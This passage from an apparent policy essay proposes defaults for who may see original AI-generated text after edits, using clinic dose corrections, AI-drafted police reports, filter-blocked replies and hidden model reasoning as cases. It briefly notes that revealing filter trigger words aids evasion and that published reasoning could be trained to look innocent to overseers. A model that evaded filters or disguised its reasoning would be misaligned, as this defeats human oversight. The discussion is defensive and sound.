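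His complaint points to a deeper problem with narrow access, which is that the organisation that made an edit usually also describes it. A clinic whose filter spoiled a correct dose has a reason to log the change as a formatting fix, and a patient who sees only that label can't tell that it's false. This is a strong argument for letting an outsider read the original, but the outsider could be an auditor or a court rather than the patient or the public. The patient might reply that the organisation often chooses and pays the auditor, and that going to court costs more than most mistakes are worth.

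The removed text can do harm. A patient who sees both the original and corrected doses may follow the wrong one, and a recipe for poison is as dangerous in an archive as on a screen. A clear label deals with most of the danger from the dose, just as a line through an old entry does in a paper chart, but it can't make the recipe safe. For the dose, the HIPAA test is a useful guide because it requires judging whether a particular disclosure is likely to endanger someone, rather than assuming that patients can't cope with mistakes.

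Other people's privacy is a better reason to remove parts of an original than to withhold all of it. If an AI scribe's draft of a patient's visit note mentions her brother's drinking, the clinic can mask that sentence and release the rest. But masking is another edit, so a patient who distrusts the clinic's first edit has to trust this one too, unless she can check that the remaining text is unchanged and see where text was removed.

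Companies have a reasonable interest in protecting trade secrets, especially from publication, because a competitor could train a model on millions of published reasoning texts. A competitor would learn very little from one text that a judge reads under seal. Protecting trade secrets therefore justifies restricting who reads a text and what they do with it, but seldom justifies keeping it from everyone outside the company.

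Professionals may also edit less candidly if they expect an audience. Suppose an AI scribe drafts "patient seems to be exaggerating" and the doctor deletes it because it is unfair. If patients could read every deletion, this patient would see an insult that no person had written. A doctor who foresaw that might stop using the scribe or, worse, make fewer corrections to leave less of a record. It is unclear how often this would happen. The record also protects the doctor, because it shows that she rejected the remark. A reasonable compromise is to withhold routine drafts from patients and supervisors unless there is a complaint about that visit.

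### A proposed default

| Party | Notice | Explanation | Original | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Yes, if the meaning changed | Yes | On request, unless dangerous | Receipt |
| Person described | On request | On request | The parts about them, on request | Receipt, or through a regulator |
| Editor | Yes | Yes | The text they edited | For their own edits |
| Deployer | Yes | Yes | Named staff, for a recorded purpose | Yes |
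| Provider | For its own model's output | Kind of edit | Its own model's output | Yes |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | Samples, and more if they show a problem | The whole log |
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | On a reasoned request | Yes |
| Court and opposing party | Yes | Yes | What is relevant, with limits on its use | Yes |
| Researcher | Totals | Totals for each kind | Redacted samples, after approval | For the redacted copy |
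| Public | That the product edits, and how often | Kinds of edit, as totals | No | Published root hashes |

This default is a judgement about what would work, and existing law supports some rows much better than others. Courts and regulators already have most of the access it gives them, but none of the rules described above requires a company to tell every reader when software has changed the meaning of an AI text.

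In the clinic, the reader is also the person described, but elsewhere they are often different people. A prosecutor, for example, reads a police report that describes a suspect and several witnesses. The suspect and each witness have a claim to see the sentences about themselves, but no obvious claim to see the rest.

The table deliberately limits what the model provider can see. The provider needs to know that its model wrote "twice a day" and that someone had to correct the dose. It doesn't need the nurse's later notes about the patient, and the clinic shouldn't send them just because the software makes it easy.

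Many people would reject this default. Consumer groups may think readers should get the original automatically, because few people ask for something they don't know exists. Malpractice insurers who want clinics to delete recordings would probably worry that a right to request originals would encourage lawsuits. Some privacy advocates would prefer a shorter retention period, which protects people from the clinic as well as from outsiders. AI companies are unlikely to welcome requests for text they have worked to keep confidential.

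### Safeguards

Under current international guidance on AI agents, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during a task and afterwards. The preferred arrangement is detailed, protected logs for the organisation that runs the agent and a simpler record of actions for the user. The guidance does not settle the difficult question of who is authorised, and the organisation that runs the log normally decides.

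The most useful safeguard is therefore keeping editing separate from control of the log. In the clinic, the nurse can edit a message but can't delete a log entry. The technician who runs the log can copy and back up the entries but can't read the texts, because a manager holds the key. The manager can read a text but can't alter the log. Two of them would have to cooperate to hide a bad edit. In a clinic with four employees, two people may well do so, so a small organisation needs to involve someone from outside.

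Every time someone opens an original, the system should record who did it, when and for what purpose. *Pankki S* shows why the purpose matters, since dates alone wouldn't have told J.M. whether his colleagues had a good reason to look at his data. These records should also go in the tamper-evident log, because otherwise an employee could read a neighbour's messages and then delete the evidence without anyone noticing.

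Emergencies need an exception. Suppose the patient arrives at a hospital unconscious at three in the morning, and the clinic's app had streamed "twice a day" to her phone before the filter caught it. The doctor treating her needs to know what she read and can't wait for a manager to approve access. Many hospital systems have a "break the glass" function that lets the doctor in immediately after giving a reason. The system then alerts a reviewer, who checks the reason the next day. Without that review, staff soon learn that they can use the function to open any file quickly, even when there is no emergency.

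An independent custodian can hold an organisation's log. If the clinic encrypts the texts before sending them, the custodian can't read them, and the clinic can't change the custodian's copy. A third party must hold a spare key, or the clinic could make the texts unreadable by losing its own. A custodian is most valuable when a company fails or changes hands. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, as CBS News reported, it was unclear who would end up with its chat logs. A contract with a custodian could have settled that.

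Redacted copies let researchers and opposing lawyers work without seeing people's personal details. Someone other than the original editor should make them, and a third person should compare a sample with the originals. Redacting too much is also a failure: a judge called OpenAI's first set of redacted chats unusable. A redactable signature would let recipients check that the remaining text hasn't been altered.

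### The clinic's dose correction

Under the default, the patient's message would include a short note: "Our software corrected the dose in this message to match your prescription." The clinic wouldn't add one when the filter fixes a comma, because patients stop reading notes that appear on every message.

If the patient asks for the original, the clinic shows her "Take 20 mg twice a day" with a line through it, next to the correct dose. The clinic could refuse if a health professional thought seeing the wrong dose was likely to endanger her, perhaps because she is confused and has already taken too much once. A second professional would then review the refusal, as under HIPAA. The clinic could still show the original to a relative or lawyer who acts for her, unless that would also be dangerous.

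The default needs one change for text that appears on the screen before the filter acts. By then she has seen the wrong dose, so withholding it protects nobody. The clinic should tell her straight away, in plain words, that the earlier dose was wrong, and phone her if the drug is dangerous.

Some clinicians would object that even the short line makes patients anxious about a mistake the clinic caught, and that pharmacies don't tell customers about every label they reprint. This is the best objection to automatic notice. But the patient is often the only person who knows that the prescription on file is out of date, so she can help catch that error.

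### A police draft

A sergeant who approves AI-assisted reports should see the AI's draft beside the final text, with the differences marked. The sergeants in Adams's study couldn't recognise AI-assisted reports, so an explanation that only names the software would help them little.

By default, the prosecutor would get the draft with every report, and the defendant would get it in every case that leads to charges. This goes further than Brady, because nobody would first have to decide whether the draft was favourable to the defence. It also has few drawbacks, since the department could mask a victim's address or an informant's name, and a judge could read the unmasked draft if the defence objected.

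Some people mentioned in an AI draft of a police report are never charged. If the AI misheard a name and accused a neighbour of theft, and the officer corrected it, publishing the draft would spread a false accusation. The public should instead get totals that identify nobody, such as how many reports used AI and how often officers changed a material fact.

Drafts are harder to verify here than in the clinic, because the police department and Axon both have a stake in the result. The department could send the root hash of its drafts to the local court every day. The court's staff would learn nothing about any case, but a defence lawyer could later check that the draft in the file was the one that existed on the night of the arrest.

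Police unions would probably reject automatic disclosure, since officers already fear accusations of misconduct over paperwork. Defence lawyers might object that it discloses too little, and ask for every intermediate edit and the notes the officer gave the AI. They have a good case for seeing the notes, because a fact in the draft may have come from the officer.

### Dangerous instructions removed by a filter

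When a filter blocks a model's instructions for making a poison, the user should learn that a filter replaced the reply and which broad category it applied. The company shouldn't say which words triggered the filter, because someone could use that to get around it. The user, the public and the clinic's ordinary staff shouldn't see the original. A small safety team needs some of the originals, and a regulator may need to inspect a few of them, preferably on the company's computers so that no copy leaves the company.

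The filter will also block harmless replies. A chemistry teacher who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix may get a refusal, and she can't show that the filter was wrong without the text it removed. She needs to be able to appeal to a reviewer who didn't write the filter's rules, and who reads the original and either releases it or confirms the refusal. This is similar to the review by a second professional under HIPAA.

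A user can appeal a blocked reply only while the original text exists. If the company deletes most blocked replies within days, as seems right for poison recipes, it has to tell the user promptly, and she has only those few days to object, because nobody can show whether the filter was right once the text is gone.

People who worry about biological and chemical weapons might reject even this because they think no company should store such texts. Critics of content filtering might object that users will have to trust a reviewer who works for the company. An outside reviewer would partly address that objection, but each additional person who reads a dangerous text adds risk.

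### Raw model reasoning

Users shouldn't automatically see a model's full reasoning, mainly because publication could put pressure on the company to train the reasoning to look innocent. They should know that they are reading a summary and see a mark wherever the summariser left out something that bears on the answer, such as a doubt about the dose. The product's developer would have to pass that mark on to users.

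Auditors, regulators and courts should be able to read the original in confidence. They should also receive the request, the answer and a list of the model's actions, because companies may object that outsiders will mistake a half-finished thought for a decision, and that can happen. Companies that fear copying would probably still resist, and some advocates of open AI would call this access far too narrow, since people who run open-weight models can already read everything.

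European patients may be able to get part of the stored reasoning anyway. If it discusses a patient by name, those passages are information about her, and the GDPR's right to a copy could cover them. The provider could argue that the reasoning is a trade secret, but after *Pankki S*, that argument is more likely to justify giving her extracts than giving her nothing.

Some customers already hold an encrypted copy of the reasoning from the time of the reply, which makes the original easier to check. Suppose the clinic's patient sues and the model's reasoning matters to the case. The clinic gives its encrypted copy to the court, and the provider decrypts it while an independent expert watches. The expert then compares the reasoning with the summary the nurse saw. If the summary left out doubts about the dose, the court gives the lawyers the passage containing them and keeps the other 20,000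 tokens sealed.
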